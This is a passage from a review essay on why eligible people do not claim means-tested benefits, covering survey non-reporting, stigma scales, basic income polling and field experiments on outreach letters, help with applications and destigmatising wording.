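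Officials may also define need differently from researchers. Studies that judge eligibility for China's rural Dibao by income estimate that around 90% of eligible people do not receive it and around 90% of recipients do not qualify. Village committees also consider illness, disability, vehicles and the state of the house. The apparent errors shrink when researchers use a broader measure of need.

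Errors in recorded receipt can be just as large. Suppose 80 of 100 eligible households receive a benefit, but a quarter of the 80 do not mention it in a survey. The survey will show a take-up rate of 60%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that stigma kept 20 households from claiming a benefit they actually receive.

In Germany, Harnisch estimated that 44% of eligible people received the working-age minimum income in 2014. Bruckmeier, Riphahn and Wiemers, who linked survey answers to benefit records, put the rate between 63% and 65%. Frey and Hyee report both estimates. The studies differ in other ways, but some of the gap probably arises because survey respondents don't report all the benefits they receive.

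Britain's official estimates already use such links. DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) explains that statisticians match a household survey to benefit records to see who receives Pension Credit, then use a model of the rules to find people who are entitled but do not receive it. They publish a caseload rate, which is the share of entitled households that receive the benefit, and an expenditure rate, which is the share of the money those households are entitled to that is paid. If five households are owed £90 a week and all claim, while five others are owed £10 and none claim, the caseload rate is 50% and the expenditure rate is 90%. In practice, the expenditure rate is usually higher.

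Survey revisions make trends in take-up hard to judge. The Food and Nutrition Service called the 88% rate for SNAP the highest in nearly 50 years of estimates, but its parent department, USDA, warned against comparing the new rates with any earlier ones because they use new population weights from the Census Bureau. *Trends in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Participation Rates* (Vigil and Rahimi, 2024), the source of the estimate, also counts people as eligible only if they meet the federal limits on income and assets, so it leaves out those who qualify only because their state has set a higher limit.

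### Recipients who do not report their benefits

Celhay, Bruce Meyer and Nikolas Mittag used unreported benefits, which most researchers treat as a nuisance, as evidence of stigma. People who receive food stamps already know about the programme and have filled in the forms, so neither ignorance nor paperwork can explain why some don't mention the benefit in a survey, but shame or forgetfulness might. To separate these two explanations, they tested whether recipients were more likely to report their benefits in neighbourhoods where more people received them, as models of social norms predict.

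One study linked two Census Bureau surveys to records of every monthly payment of SNAP and cash welfare in New York State from 2007 to 2012. The main survey, the American Community Survey, included 79,707 households that had received SNAP and 14,595 that had received cash welfare. The smaller Current Population Survey included 2,763 and 727. In the main survey, 25% of SNAP households and 59% of cash welfare households did not report the benefit. In the smaller survey, the shares were 36% and 59%. Few people reported a benefit they had not received.

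The researchers also used the benefit records to measure local participation, defined as the number of recipients in each census tract (an area of about 4,000 people) divided by the number of homes. It averaged 30% for SNAP and 5% for cash welfare. The table shows how many percentage points non-reporting changed when local participation was 10 percentage points higher.

| Main survey | SNAP | Cash welfare |
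|---|---|---|
| All recipients, simple comparison | −2.0 | −6.2 |
| After allowing for household income | −0.9 | −1.2* |
| After allowing for many other differences | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Using distance to the welfare office | −1.5 | −0.9* |
| Replies by post only | −0.2* | −2.6* |
| Telephone and face-to-face interviews only | −1.3 | −3.5 |

*Could easily be due to chance.

The SNAP effect halves once the comparison allows for income, because recipients with higher incomes are less likely to report a benefit and tend to live where fewer people claim. It then barely changes when the researchers also allow for age, race, education, family type, county, the length and size of the benefit, and the time since the last payment. They take this stability as a sign that no hidden difference explains the result. The argument works well for SNAP but is much less convincing for cash welfare, where the estimate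 falls from 6.2 to 1.2 and then rises to 3.2.

Something the survey does not record could make people in some neighbourhoods both more likely to claim and more likely to say so. To address this, the researchers used distance to the nearest welfare office. People who live further away claim less, presumably because applying takes more time and travel. Each extra kilometre lowers local SNAP participation by about half a percentage point. Distance should affect whether recipients admit to receiving the benefit only through the number of neighbours who claim. If so, differences in participation that come from distance alone give a cleaner test of whether neighbours' claiming affects what recipients report.

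This test showed a fall of 1.5 points for SNAP, with a margin of error from roughly 0.4 to 2.7. The results for cash welfare, and for both programmes in the smaller survey, were too imprecise to be useful.

The distance test would fail if people living near an office answered more accurately because they were better informed, for example about the programme's name. Comparing interviews with posted forms helps to check this, because better information should improve both kinds of reply, whereas shame should matter more when a person has to answer a stranger out loud. Among SNAP recipients, 16% of those who replied by post did not report the benefit, compared with 30% of those who spoke to an interviewer. Local participation made a clear difference in interviews and almost none by post. The distance method showed a sharper contrast, with an effect of 2.2 points in interviews and almost zero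 by post. For cash welfare, the postal effect was also negative and not much smaller than the interview effect, so the comparison does little to separate shame from information.

The Census Bureau did not assign people to interviews at random. It telephoned or visited only those who had not returned the form, and they were younger, slightly poorer and more likely to have a job. The higher rate of non-reporting in interviews may therefore partly reflect who was interviewed. This selection does not easily explain why local participation mattered in interviews but not by post. The researchers also checked whether people in areas with many recipients were more cooperative in general, and found that local participation made no difference to whether people answered a question about their earnings.

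The effect is real but small. Going from a neighbourhood where 10% of homes receive SNAP to one where 50% do would lower non-reporting by about 3.5 points, from an average of 25%. If the trend continued to a place where everyone received SNAP, about 19% of recipients would still not report it. The trend may not hold that far, but the calculation suggests that most non-reporting has other causes, such as poor memory.

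The method could understate stigma for two reasons. It detects only stigma that varies between neighbourhoods, so it would miss shame that all recipients in New York felt equally. It also leaves out people who were too ashamed to claim. They are probably most common where few neighbours claim, so the people who do claim in those areas are unusually unashamed, which hides some of the difference between areas.

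This finding is only indirect evidence about take-up, though. Leaving a benefit out of a survey costs nothing, while not claiming it can cost hundreds of dollars a month, so someone might be ashamed enough to hide food stamps from an interviewer and still use them every week. Celhay and his co-authors think the stigma of reporting a benefit and the stigma of claiming it are likely to be similar. They add that people who hide their benefits cannot tell their neighbours how to apply. If so, stigma also worsens the lack of information.

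### When the rules change

When a government changes who can claim a benefit, or how, researchers can see whether people who were eligible all along behave differently. But most reforms change several things at once. When Austria introduced a new minimum income, it also simplified applications and made other changes, and take-up rose from 47% in 2009 to 70% in 2015. Less paperwork must have helped, but researchers can't tell how much from these two rates alone.

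Homonoff and Somerville's study of SNAP renewals, which Ko and Moffitt review, comes closest to isolating the effect of paperwork. Recipients have to prove from time to time that they still qualify. Some got a later date for this than others, more or less by chance, which left them less time to sort out missing documents. They were 22% less likely to re-enrol than those with earlier dates. Stigma cannot explain the difference, because everyone in both groups was already on SNAP and their neighbours learned nothing new about them. Those who dropped out because of a late date were as needy as the average recipient.

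**Wider eligibility for food stamps.** The federal government lets states raise the income limit for SNAP from 130% of the poverty line to as much as 200%. Anders and Rafkin found that raising the limit increased enrolment among people who already qualified. They compared enrolment as states changed their limits, looking at people whose incomes were below the old limit and whose benefits did not change.

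At least three things could explain the increase. A programme that reaches further up the income scale may seem less like something for the desperate. People who were unsure whether they qualified may become surer when the limit rises well above their income, and may hear more about the programme from others. Many states also dropped their savings tests, so everybody needed fewer documents. Enrolment records alone do not show how much each contributed, so Anders and Rafkin's argument that information matters more than stigma rests on a survey and an online experiment that they added.

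That result applies to a programme that stayed means-tested. Raising the limit to twice the poverty line still leaves out most Americans, so a claim still reveals that the household has a low income. Stigma may fall only when the limit is removed.

American schools have traditionally given free lunches to children from poor families, sold them at a reduced price to those slightly better off, and charged the rest. Parents usually had to fill in a form about their income. A federal option that went nationwide in 2014 lets schools in poorer areas make meals free for every pupil and stop collecting the forms.

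In *Let Them Eat Lunch*, Schwartz and Rothbart (2020) compared changes in pupils' lunch habits at New York City middle schools that made lunch free for all with changes at other schools. The share of non-poor pupils who ate school lunch rose by 11 percentage points. The lower price can explain much of that increase. Among poor pupils, most of whom could already eat free or cheaply, the share rose by 5.4 points.

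Price explains much less of the increase among poor pupils. Some of them had probably never returned the form. Others may have stopped worrying that a free lunch would mark them out, or may have joined friends who had started to eat in the canteen. The reform removed the form and the visible difference between pupils on the same day, so the overall figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. Schools enrol some children automatically, using SNAP records. Their parents never had to fill in the form, so an increase among those children would be better evidence of lower stigma or of the influence of friends.

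**The charge on UK Child Benefit.** Child Benefit went to all families until January 2013, when the government began to take it back from those in which one parent earned more than £50,000. The charge rose with income, and at £60,000 it equalled the whole benefit. In 2024 the government raised these limits to £60,000 and £80,000. Parents above the lower limit could take the money and repay it through a tax return, or claim but opt out of the payments. A claim without payments still protects the pension record of a parent who stays at home.

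Take-up fell from 96% in 2014–15, the second full year of the charge, to 93% in 2016–17, a drop Frey and Hyee describe as small but significant. A slow decline would be expected if most families who already claimed stayed registered while some high-earning parents of new babies never applied. A parent earning £70,000 at the time gained no money by claiming and might have had to file a tax return, so she could have decided not to apply without feeling ashamed. Because the loss of money and the extra paperwork began together, their effects can't be separated using the national take-up rate.

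The charge might also have made Child Benefit look more like welfare and put off poorer parents who did not have to pay it. A fall in claims among families with incomes well below £50,000 would be evidence of that, but the national rate combines them with high earners. Any such effect must have been small by 2016–17, when 93% of eligible families were still claiming.

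## Surveys of stigma and of public support

Benefit records show who claims but not why, so researchers have also asked people how they would feel about receiving help. In one of the most thorough attempts, Lasky Fink et al. ran four surveys of 11,164 Americans between August 2024 and May 2025.

### A scale for stigma

The researchers asked 1,528 people how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with 49 statements adapted from earlier research. Each person answered about one means-tested programme, such as SNAP or Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for poor Americans. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, and found four groups. They checked these with another 1,260 people and kept 15 statements.

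| Kind of stigma | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 4 | "Most people who receive SNAP waste money when they have it." |
| Internalised | 4 | "I would be ashamed if I received SNAP." |
| Anticipated, general | 4 | "Other people would look down on me if they knew I received SNAP." |
| Anticipated, in treatment by officials | 3 | "I would be treated poorly when applying for SNAP." |

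One reason to distinguish the four kinds of stigma is that they can move in opposite directions. College graduates were less inclined than other people to think badly of claimants (0.15 SD lower on societal stigma) but more inclined to think badly of themselves for claiming (0.11 SD higher on internalised stigma).

In the next survey, 4,376 people each read a short description of one of seven programmes, chosen at random, and then answered the 15 questions about it. Six of the programmes were means-tested, and the other was Social Security, the American state pension and disability scheme. Stigma was between 0.31 and 0.74 SD higher for the means-tested programmes than for Social Security. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical score for a means-tested programme was between the 62nd and 77th percentiles of the scores for Social Security.

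This gap may not be due to the means test alone. Workers pay into Social Security, and most of the people who draw it are old, so respondents may see it as earned. Internalised stigma also differed a good deal among the means-tested programmes, and was 0.47 SD higher for TANF, the cash welfare programme, than for Medicaid.

### Stigma and willingness to apply

Respondents also said whether they would apply for the programme if eligible. Among those on low incomes, people who scored one standard deviation higher on internalised stigma were 18.8 percentage points less likely to say yes. The difference was 12.3 points for societal stigma and smaller for the two kinds of anticipated stigma. How people would see themselves seems to matter more than how they expect neighbours or officials to treat them.

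These figures come from comparisons that adjust for income, race, education, political views and whether the person already receives benefits, but they are still correlations. Someone who has decided for other reasons never to apply may believe and report that shame is the reason. People who dislike government programmes in general might also answer both sets of questions negatively.

About 59% of respondents said they would apply for TANF, but actual take-up was only 28% in 2012. Part of the difference may be that people can easily ignore the work requirements and paperwork when answering a survey. A field experiment on rental assistance gives better evidence that shame affects behaviour. In Lasky-Fink and Linos's *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, wording meant to reduce stigma raised application requests by about 18%.

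Stigma may also reduce take-up indirectly, even among people who feel no shame, if it leads voters to support more demanding rules for claimants. People who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on societal stigma were 0.40 SD more tolerant of requirements such as work rules and proof of eligibility, and 0.27 to 0.35 SD less supportive of spending more to help the poor. Lasky Fink et al. conclude that societal stigma predicts tolerance of such burdens better than political ideology does. The result is less striking than it sounds, because anyone who believes that most claimants do not contribute their fair share already has a reason to want stricter rules, and the whole model explains only 27% of the differences between people.

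### Comparing invented programmes

To find out which features of a programme cause stigma, Lasky Fink et al. asked another 4,000 people to compare hypothetical programmes. Each person saw four pairs and picked the programme in each that they would be more ashamed to join, or answered that there was no difference. Three similar questions covered the other kinds of stigma. The programmes varied in ten features, including the kind of help, how long it lasted, the income limit, what recipients had to do, and how many of them were Black, female, immigrants or unemployed. A computer set these features at random, so if people picked programmes with a low income limit more often, the limit must be the reason.

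| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of being picked as more shameful (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit of $10,000 for a family of three | Limit of $58,000 | +3.9 to +4.9* |
| Help in kind | Unrestricted cash | −1.9 |
| Cash with limits on its use | Unrestricted cash | −1.3 |
| Strict requirements, among conservatives | Light requirements | −3.7 |
| Strict requirements, among liberals | Light requirements | +3.2 |

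*Range across all four kinds of stigma.

A programme for the very poorest therefore carried more stigma than one that also reached families on modest incomes. But respondents would feel more ashamed to take unrestricted cash than help in kind, and they thought other people would look down on them more for it, by the same 1.9 points. A basic income seems to have opposing effects on stigma, because opening a programme to more people lowers it and removing restrictions on the money raises it.

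Other results also count against a basic income, which is cash for general expenses, paid for life. Help lasting up to six months carried less stigma than help lasting up to five years, and help with healthcare or housing carried less than help with "general expenses".

Adding the effects in the table gives a rough estimate of what would happen if a government replaced a strict, in-kind programme for the very poorest with unrestricted cash, light requirements and the higher income limit. Liberals would become about 5 or 6 points less likely to pick the programme as the more shameful one, and conservatives about 1 point more likely. This estimate assumes that the effects simply add up, and that the income limit and the cash matter equally to both groups, which may be wrong. It suggests that the same reform could reduce shame among liberals and leave it unchanged, or slightly worse, among conservatives.

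The conservative response fits Besley and Coate's suggestion that work requirements can reduce stigma. Liberals seem to see the same requirements as an insult. The two reactions nearly cancel out, so a national average would not show them.

Lasky Fink et al. report no result for a payment to everyone. They based the features on real benefit programmes, and the highest income limit they report, $58,000, still excludes many American families. Besley and Coate's statistical stigma disappears when everybody claims, so the effect of raising the limit from $10,000 to $58,000 may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

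The effects of cash and of light requirements could also change once a program covers everyone, because people are unlikely to suspect everyone, including themselves, of being lazy or careless with money. Contempt for those who stop working might remain. Adding "everyone" to the list of income limits in a survey like this one would be an inexpensive way to start testing this.

### British and Nordic surveys

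European surveys used different questions from the American ones, so the patterns of stigma can be compared but not the levels. Baumberg Geiger (2015), in *The stigma of claiming benefits*, analysed interviews with 2,601 people in Britain in May 2012, of whom 1,123 had claimed benefits or tax credits in the past year. For each of five benefits, between 10% and 12% agreed that people should feel ashamed to claim it, and between 16% and 19% thought that people in general would agree. About 58% disagreed that officials and others generally treat claimants with respect.

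About 27% said that at least one shame-related reason would make them less likely to claim, or had delayed a claim. About 17% mentioned their own feelings, such as pride, and 13% mentioned having to give personal information or the way officials would treat them. Only 4% mentioned the reactions of family, friends or neighbours. This agrees with the American finding that internalised stigma matters most, and it weakens the argument for universal payments that neighbours learn nothing about the people who receive them. A universal payment may still help with the claimant's own feelings, because she does not have to think of herself as needing charity.

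Respondents may have understated their shame because admitting to it is also embarrassing, and Celhay relies on a similar reluctance. Baumberg Geiger asked what would make people less likely to claim, not what would stop them, so 27% is not an estimate of how many eligible people don't claim because of stigma.

Stigma varied little between his five benefits, but all of them were mainly for working-age people in need, so he had no universal benefit to compare them with. He does cite Swedish figures for a wider range of benefits, published by Albrekt Larsen in 2006. In that survey, 68% of Swedes said people often look down on recipients of social assistance, the means-tested last resort, against 19% for unemployment benefit and 4% for the basic pension. The pension figure may be low because old people attract little contempt under any system. Unemployment benefit is a closer comparison, because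 many people on social assistance are also out of work. The gap between those two suggests that the type of benefit matters, though people on social assistance may also have been poor or out of work for longer.

The British survey provides some evidence that stigma does not fade where many people claim. People in neighbourhoods with many claimants were 5.4 percentage points more likely to agree that claiming should be shameful, but less likely to say that shame would affect their own decision to claim. Baumberg Geiger suggests that people there may see themselves as deserving and others as not, or that they know from experience that need eventually outweighs shame. In New York, by contrast, recipients were slightly less likely to hide their food stamps where more of their neighbours received them. Both results are consistent with people becoming more willing to claim as others do so, without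 thinking any better of claimants.

In a British survey that YouGov ran for the University of Bristol in June 2025, 71% of 4,000 adults thought claiming benefits should not be a shameful experience, but 68% of claimants had felt bad about needing support. *Stigma in the System*, published by Turn2us, the charity that commissioned the research, also reports that 64% of claimants felt the system was trying to catch them out and 67% often worried that they would lose their benefits.

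Lack of information was a more common reason for late claims than shame. Among claimants who had waited two months or more, 61% had not known that they were eligible or had not been sure what they could get, while 29% had been embarrassed about what people would think or had not seen themselves as someone who claims. The figures cover only people who eventually claimed, so they exclude anyone who never claimed because of shame.

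### Support for basic income

Stigma concerns how people see an existing benefit, whereas polls on basic income measure opinions of a hypothetical one. Those opinions depend heavily on who would get the money and who would pay.

Earlier American polls found the public divided or mildly opposed. In 2018 Gallup found that 48% supported a guaranteed minimum income for workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence, including 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, according to SciPol's *Gallup poll*. Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* reports that in a 2020 survey more people opposed than supported a payment to all adult citizens, although young people favoured it by about two to one.

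Polls from 2026 show more support. In July, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 59% of voters in favour of a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies. A Rasmussen poll for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, measured support for a basic income paid for by technology companies and given to every American, whether or not they had lost a job. It found 62% of voters in favour, including 60% of conservatives, according to The Western Journal, a conservative site whose writer finds the result troubling. Support among conservatives in this poll was more than double the Republican figure from 2018, though the two groups are not quite the same.

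Some of the increase may reflect worry about jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. But the newer questions name a company as the payer, unlike the older ones, so the polls cannot show how much opinion has changed.

The 2018 poll best shows how people respond when asked about their own taxes. Only 46% of supporters were willing to pay more personal tax for the scheme, while 80% wanted companies to pay more. Supporters made up 48% of the sample, so about 22% of all respondents both wanted the programme and would pay more tax for it. A $12,000 grant for every adult would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, which technology companies alone are unlikely to pay. Support of around 60% for a basic income that somebody else pays for is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote on a tax and a payment together.

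Results also depend on the alternatives offered. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people could choose any number of policies from a list. The most popular, at 39.9%, was an "AI dividend" for all Americans, paid for by taxes on AI companies and data centres. Free retraining got 37.3% and easier access to unemployment benefits got 36.3%, so with a margin of error of about 3 points the order could easily be different. In the Data for Progress poll, basic income came last of four proposals funded from the same source. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, and better unemployment insurance had 70%.

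Americans seem to prefer help that comes with work, even when they imagine that little work is left. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports on a Blue Rose Research poll that asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters leaned towards the job guarantee. Younger people and non-voters were the keenest on being free to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group thought it would be a good thing. A plurality of respondents did want every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems.

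A larger survey had a similar result. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), also with Blue Rose, tested 79 economic policies and measured support after respondents had read short arguments for and against each one. More respondents supported than opposed 61 of the policies, but those on jobs and training did significantly better than income support. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacks a different Blue Rose report as a search for messages that help Democrats. This is a reason to be careful about the firm's wording, but a bias towards left-wing policies would hardly explain why basic income is less popular than jobs policies.

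None of this isolates the effect of a work condition, because a job guarantee and a basic income also differ in many other ways. A better test would describe the same payment to all respondents and tell a random half that it comes with a work requirement.

Europeans have been more favourable than Americans, at least in the one comparison that used the same question for both, though it is seven years old and covered only one European country. Hot Air's *Universal Basic Income has majority support in the UK and Canada* (2019) reports a Gallup and Northeastern University poll in which about three quarters of British and Canadian respondents supported a basic income as help for workers displaced by AI, while a slight majority of Americans opposed it. Campaigners in the European Union will start collecting signatures for an unconditional basic income on 4 January 2027, according to basic-income.eu's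 *ECI for Unconditional Basic Income in the EU*. They need a million, and four earlier attempts failed, according to *Alapjövedelem feltételek nélkül* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Even a million signatures would show only that a committed minority supports the idea in a union of about 450 million people.

### Who deserves help

Opinions on stigma and on basic income draw on ideas about who deserves support. Baumberg Geiger traces benefits stigma to a norm of reciprocity, under which people look down on someone who takes a gift and gives nothing back. They are more forgiving if the claimant is in real need, is not to blame for it and seems grateful. People make these judgements less often about benefits that claimants have paid for or receive as a right of citizenship, because they don't think of those benefits as gifts.

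Claimants apply the same tests to each other. In interviews for the Turn2us research, people who criticised newspapers' portrayal of claimants sometimes repeated the stereotypes, after making clear that they themselves were deserving. One woman was not worried about what her neighbours thought because her husband left for work each day in uniform, so they would not guess that the family received benefits.

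Judgements also depend on who people picture as the typical recipient. In the experiment with invented programmes, respondents attached more stigma to programmes whose recipients included larger shares of women, immigrants, Black people or unemployed people, and this effect was stronger among conservatives. *Measuring support for welfare policies*, an American survey experiment from August 2022, likewise found that racial stereotypes about recipients consistently predict opinions on welfare. Such stereotypes should be harder to apply to a programme open to everyone, because its recipients resemble the whole population. This is one reason to expect universal programmes to last longer.

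Someone who loses a job to a machine is easily seen as blameless, which may help explain why pollsters who ask about AI often find sympathy for income support. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Rasmussen question explicitly included people who had lost nothing and still drew 62% support. A universal payment is harder to justify by need, because it also goes to people who plainly have enough, so a voter who cares most about need could reasonably prefer the income limit.

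## Field experiments that tried to raise claiming

Researchers have worked with tax agencies, city governments and benefit offices to reduce one obstacle to claiming for a randomly chosen group, then compared how many people claimed with and without the change. They ran these experiments because surveys cannot show how many more people would claim if an obstacle disappeared.

### Letters and texts about tax credits

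Americans have to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit on a tax return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) writes to people who appear from their returns to qualify but did not claim it. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the IRS to send a second letter to 35,050 Californians who had not responded to the first. These people were due $26 million in total, and half were due $288 or more. To get the money, they only had to complete and sign a one-page worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope.

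The researchers randomly varied the letter and the worksheet. Some people got a dense, two-sided letter much like the one they had already ignored, and others got a single page in a larger font. Some worksheets included extra questions about conditions that, according to the tax records, everyone in the trial already met. Simplifying the paperwork raised the share who claimed from 14% to 23%. Putting the maximum credit in the headline of the simpler letter raised it to 31%, though larger amounts did not reliably attract more claims. Simplification helped the lowest earners most, which counts against the idea that paperwork usefully screens out people who don't need the money.

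Many of the poorest Americans never get such a letter because they don't file a tax return, which the law usually doesn't require of people on very low incomes. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, tried to reach them with six trials in California in 2018 and 2019, ranging from 38,093 to 1,084,018 households. California's tax agency, a charity and county welfare offices sent letters or text messages about the federal credit and a similar state one. Some messages gave the average credit or an estimate of the family's own, and some gave the address of a centre offering free help with tax returns. In one of the two trials with food stamp recipients, the average family qualified for an estimated $2,715.

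None of the messages had a measurable effect on tax filing or claiming. One trial covered 204,285 households that had not filed a return in the previous three years. About 9% of them filed and 2.4% claimed a credit, regardless of whether the letter looked formal or informal, gave an amount or offered the address of a help centre. People noticed the messages, since about one text in ten led to a click.

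Some recipients could not have responded. In the last trial, 43% of the food stamp households had filed that year's return before the text arrived. Four of the trials used a marketing company's list with little information about earnings, so many people on it may not have qualified. Still, the trials were large enough that even a modest effect should have been visible. Linos and colleagues think the results differed from the IRS trial's mostly because the task was different. Someone who has already filed a return only has to sign one more page, whereas someone who has never filed has to deal with the whole tax system first.

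### Information and hands-on help

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) compared giving people information with helping them apply. They wrote to older people in Pennsylvania who were on Medicaid and probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. One group got a letter and a follow-up postcard about the programme. Another also got the phone number of a charity whose staff would help them apply. According to Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025), in *Take-up of Social Benefits: Experimental Evidence from France*, the mailings alone doubled the share who enrolled, and the mailings with the offer of help tripled it.

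People who applied because of the letters had weaker claims than the average applicant, which fits the view that burdens mostly deter those who need the money less. But people who still did not apply had less education, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo argue that they may have had stronger claims. If so, the outreach missed some of the people it would have helped most.

Castell and colleagues ran two national trials with French jobseekers who received little or no unemployment benefit. In the first, in 2017, the agency that runs family, housing and income benefits invited half of 54,418 people to an hour-long meeting with a social worker, who checked which benefits they could get and could start some applications on the spot. About 21% of those invited had a meeting. Within six months, 28.4% of the invited group had received a new benefit, compared with 26.7% of those not invited. If the invitation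 affected only people who had a meeting, the meeting raised their chance of receiving a new benefit from 28.6% to 36.7%.

In the other trial, a year earlier, the researchers emailed half of 40,000 jobseekers a link to a government website that calculates which benefits a person can get. About 18% completed the calculation straight away, and most of them appeared to qualify for something. Eight months later, 49.7% of the emailed group were receiving a benefit, compared with 49.4% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

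These figures exaggerate the difference between help and information, because the second trial counted people who had been on a benefit all along. Measured in the same way, the invitation to a meeting raised the share on benefits by only 0.7 percentage points, and the two effects are too close to tell apart statistically. The results within the meeting trial are better evidence that paperwork matters. About half of attendees discussed health benefits, but a different agency runs those and the social workers could not start the application, and take-up barely changed. Among the benefits the social workers could help with, meetings generally had a larger effect where the form was longer, though this comparison covers only seven types of benefit. Similarly, in a trial of American student aid by Bettinger and colleagues, help with the form raised applications but information alone did not.

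People who are offered help do not always receive it. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among those who did not attend, compared with 7 points among those who did. The 19-point figure comes from a statistical model, because nobody can observe what a meeting would have done for people who never had one. Some of them may not have had much choice, because offices stopped arranging meetings once they reached a quota. But someone who finds a form too much to deal with could plausibly also find it hard to arrange and attend an appointment.

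### Wording meant to reduce shame

Bhargava and Manoli also tested two headlines meant to make the tax credit less embarrassing. They sent one, "You may have earned a refund due to your many hours of employment," to 1,844 people. In the other, they told 1,753 people that four out of five people usually claim. Neither raised claiming. With groups of this size, a gain of less than about two percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but the headline with the credit amount raised claiming by eight points.

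Friedrichsen, König and Schmacker (2017) point out in *Welfare Stigma in the Lab* that this is a weak test of whether stigma matters. Hardly anyone sees who receives a tax credit, and the credit carries little stigma. Food stamps provide a stronger test. *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, 2023) tested messages about them on 275,977 Californian college students who probably qualified. A simpler message raised applications by 0.2 percentage points, or 7%. Wording intended to reduce the psychological burden of claiming did not raise them further, but sending a postcard as well as an email nearly doubled the application rate.

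The main evidence that wording can help comes from trials by Lasky-Fink and Linos. They covered 117,073 email addresses and households in Austin and Denver during the pandemic, when both cities offered emergency money to tenants behind on their rent. Austin sent 54,544 emails, half of which gave only information. The other half also said that falling behind was nobody's fault and that the programme was there to help all eligible residents get the assistance they deserved. Of the people sent the second version, 2.7% clicked through to the application site, compared with 2.0% of the others. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers do not know whether any of those people applied.

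In Denver, the researchers could follow people further. They sent one group of households an information postcard, a second group a postcard with similar destigmatising wording, and a third group nothing. The table shows what the households did in the following eight weeks.

| | No postcard | Information only | Information and destigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested an application form* | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
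| Submitted an application | 0.53% | 0.66% | 0.73% |

*Only the 25,229 households served by the one charity that recorded all requests. The other row covers all 62,529.

The rates are low partly because the trial covered nearly every household in the chosen neighbourhoods that seemed to rent, whether or not it owed anything. Information alone clearly raised requests, by 52%, but its 25% effect on submitted applications was not statistically significant. The postcard with destigmatising wording did significantly better than no postcard on both measures. Compared with information alone, the wording raised requests by 18% and submitted applications by 11%, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the wording had no effect, a difference in requests at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time. Detecting a gain as small as the one in submitted applications would take roughly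 eight times as many households.

Each postcard group had more tenants who received rent money by the following April than the group without a postcard. The wording meant to reduce shame added 0.04 percentage points to the gain from information, a difference that is also well within the range of chance. The Denver trial therefore gives good evidence that information helps, but only a hint that reducing shame adds to its effect.

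The hint is worth following up, because in an online experiment with 622 people on low incomes, the destigmatising postcard reduced the shame they associated with rental assistance. In another, with 636 people, it did not change how hard they thought it would be to apply. Black residents submitted 26% of applications in the group that received this postcard, compared with 17% in the group that received the information postcard and 5% in the group that received none. But the city knew the race of only about a third of the applicants, and Lasky-Fink treats this result as exploratory.

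Trying to reduce shame may also remind people of it. *Stigma and Take-up of Labor Market Assistance* (Osman and Speer, 2023) describes efforts to recruit young people in Cairo for a training programme and later a job fair, both leading to entry-level jobs that many Egyptians look down on. For the job fair, recruiters went door to door. They gave one group only practical details, and 5.9% of its members attended. They told a second group that some people might look down on such jobs but that it was important to start somewhere. They told a third group about the same prejudice, then shared accounts from people whose families respected them more for working.

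Neither message made a statistically significant difference on average. Osman and Speer used machine learning to predict who would react worst. In that group, mentioning the prejudice without answering it cut attendance by 12 percentage points. The version with encouraging accounts cut it by 4, which could be due to chance. These estimates depend on very few people, since only about 40 of the 768 who heard the first or second message came to the fair. The shame was also mainly about the jobs. When recruiters for the training programme said that it was subsidised to help people in financial hardship, applications did not change significantly.

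In the French trial, some invitations came with a leaflet that told three true stories of people who had fallen on hard times and presented benefits as a legal right. People who received it were 1.1 percentage points less likely to attend a meeting than those who got a plain letter. The extra paper in the envelope seems a more likely cause than a reminder of shame, because a leaflet that only gave information lowered attendance by 1.3 points. In later interviews, jobseekers did not remember the leaflets.

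### Claiming in front of other people

Laboratory researchers can change who sees a claim, whereas messages can only try to change how people feel about claiming. Friedrichsen and colleagues invited 441 people, nearly all of them students, to a Berlin laboratory, where they took a general knowledge quiz in groups of three. The person ranked first received €16, the second €11 and the third €6, which the third could raise to €9 by claiming a transfer. Everyone decided in advance whether they would claim if they came last, both when claiming privately on a computer screen and when claiming publicly by walking through the room to the experimenter's desk.

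The researchers also varied what a claim revealed. In some sessions the quiz determined a person's rank, so claiming showed that she had done badly, while in others rank was random. The transfer came out of the other two players' earnings in some sessions and from the experimenter in others.

| Rank depends on | Who pays for the transfer | Would claim in private | Would claim in public | Difference (percentage points) |
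|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Other players | 87.9% | 57.6% | 30.3 |
| Chance | Other players | 86.2% | 67.3% | 18.9 |
| Quiz | Experimenter | 94.2% | 76.8% | 17.4 |
| Chance | Experimenter | 91.7% | 89.6% | 2.1* |

*Could easily be due to chance.

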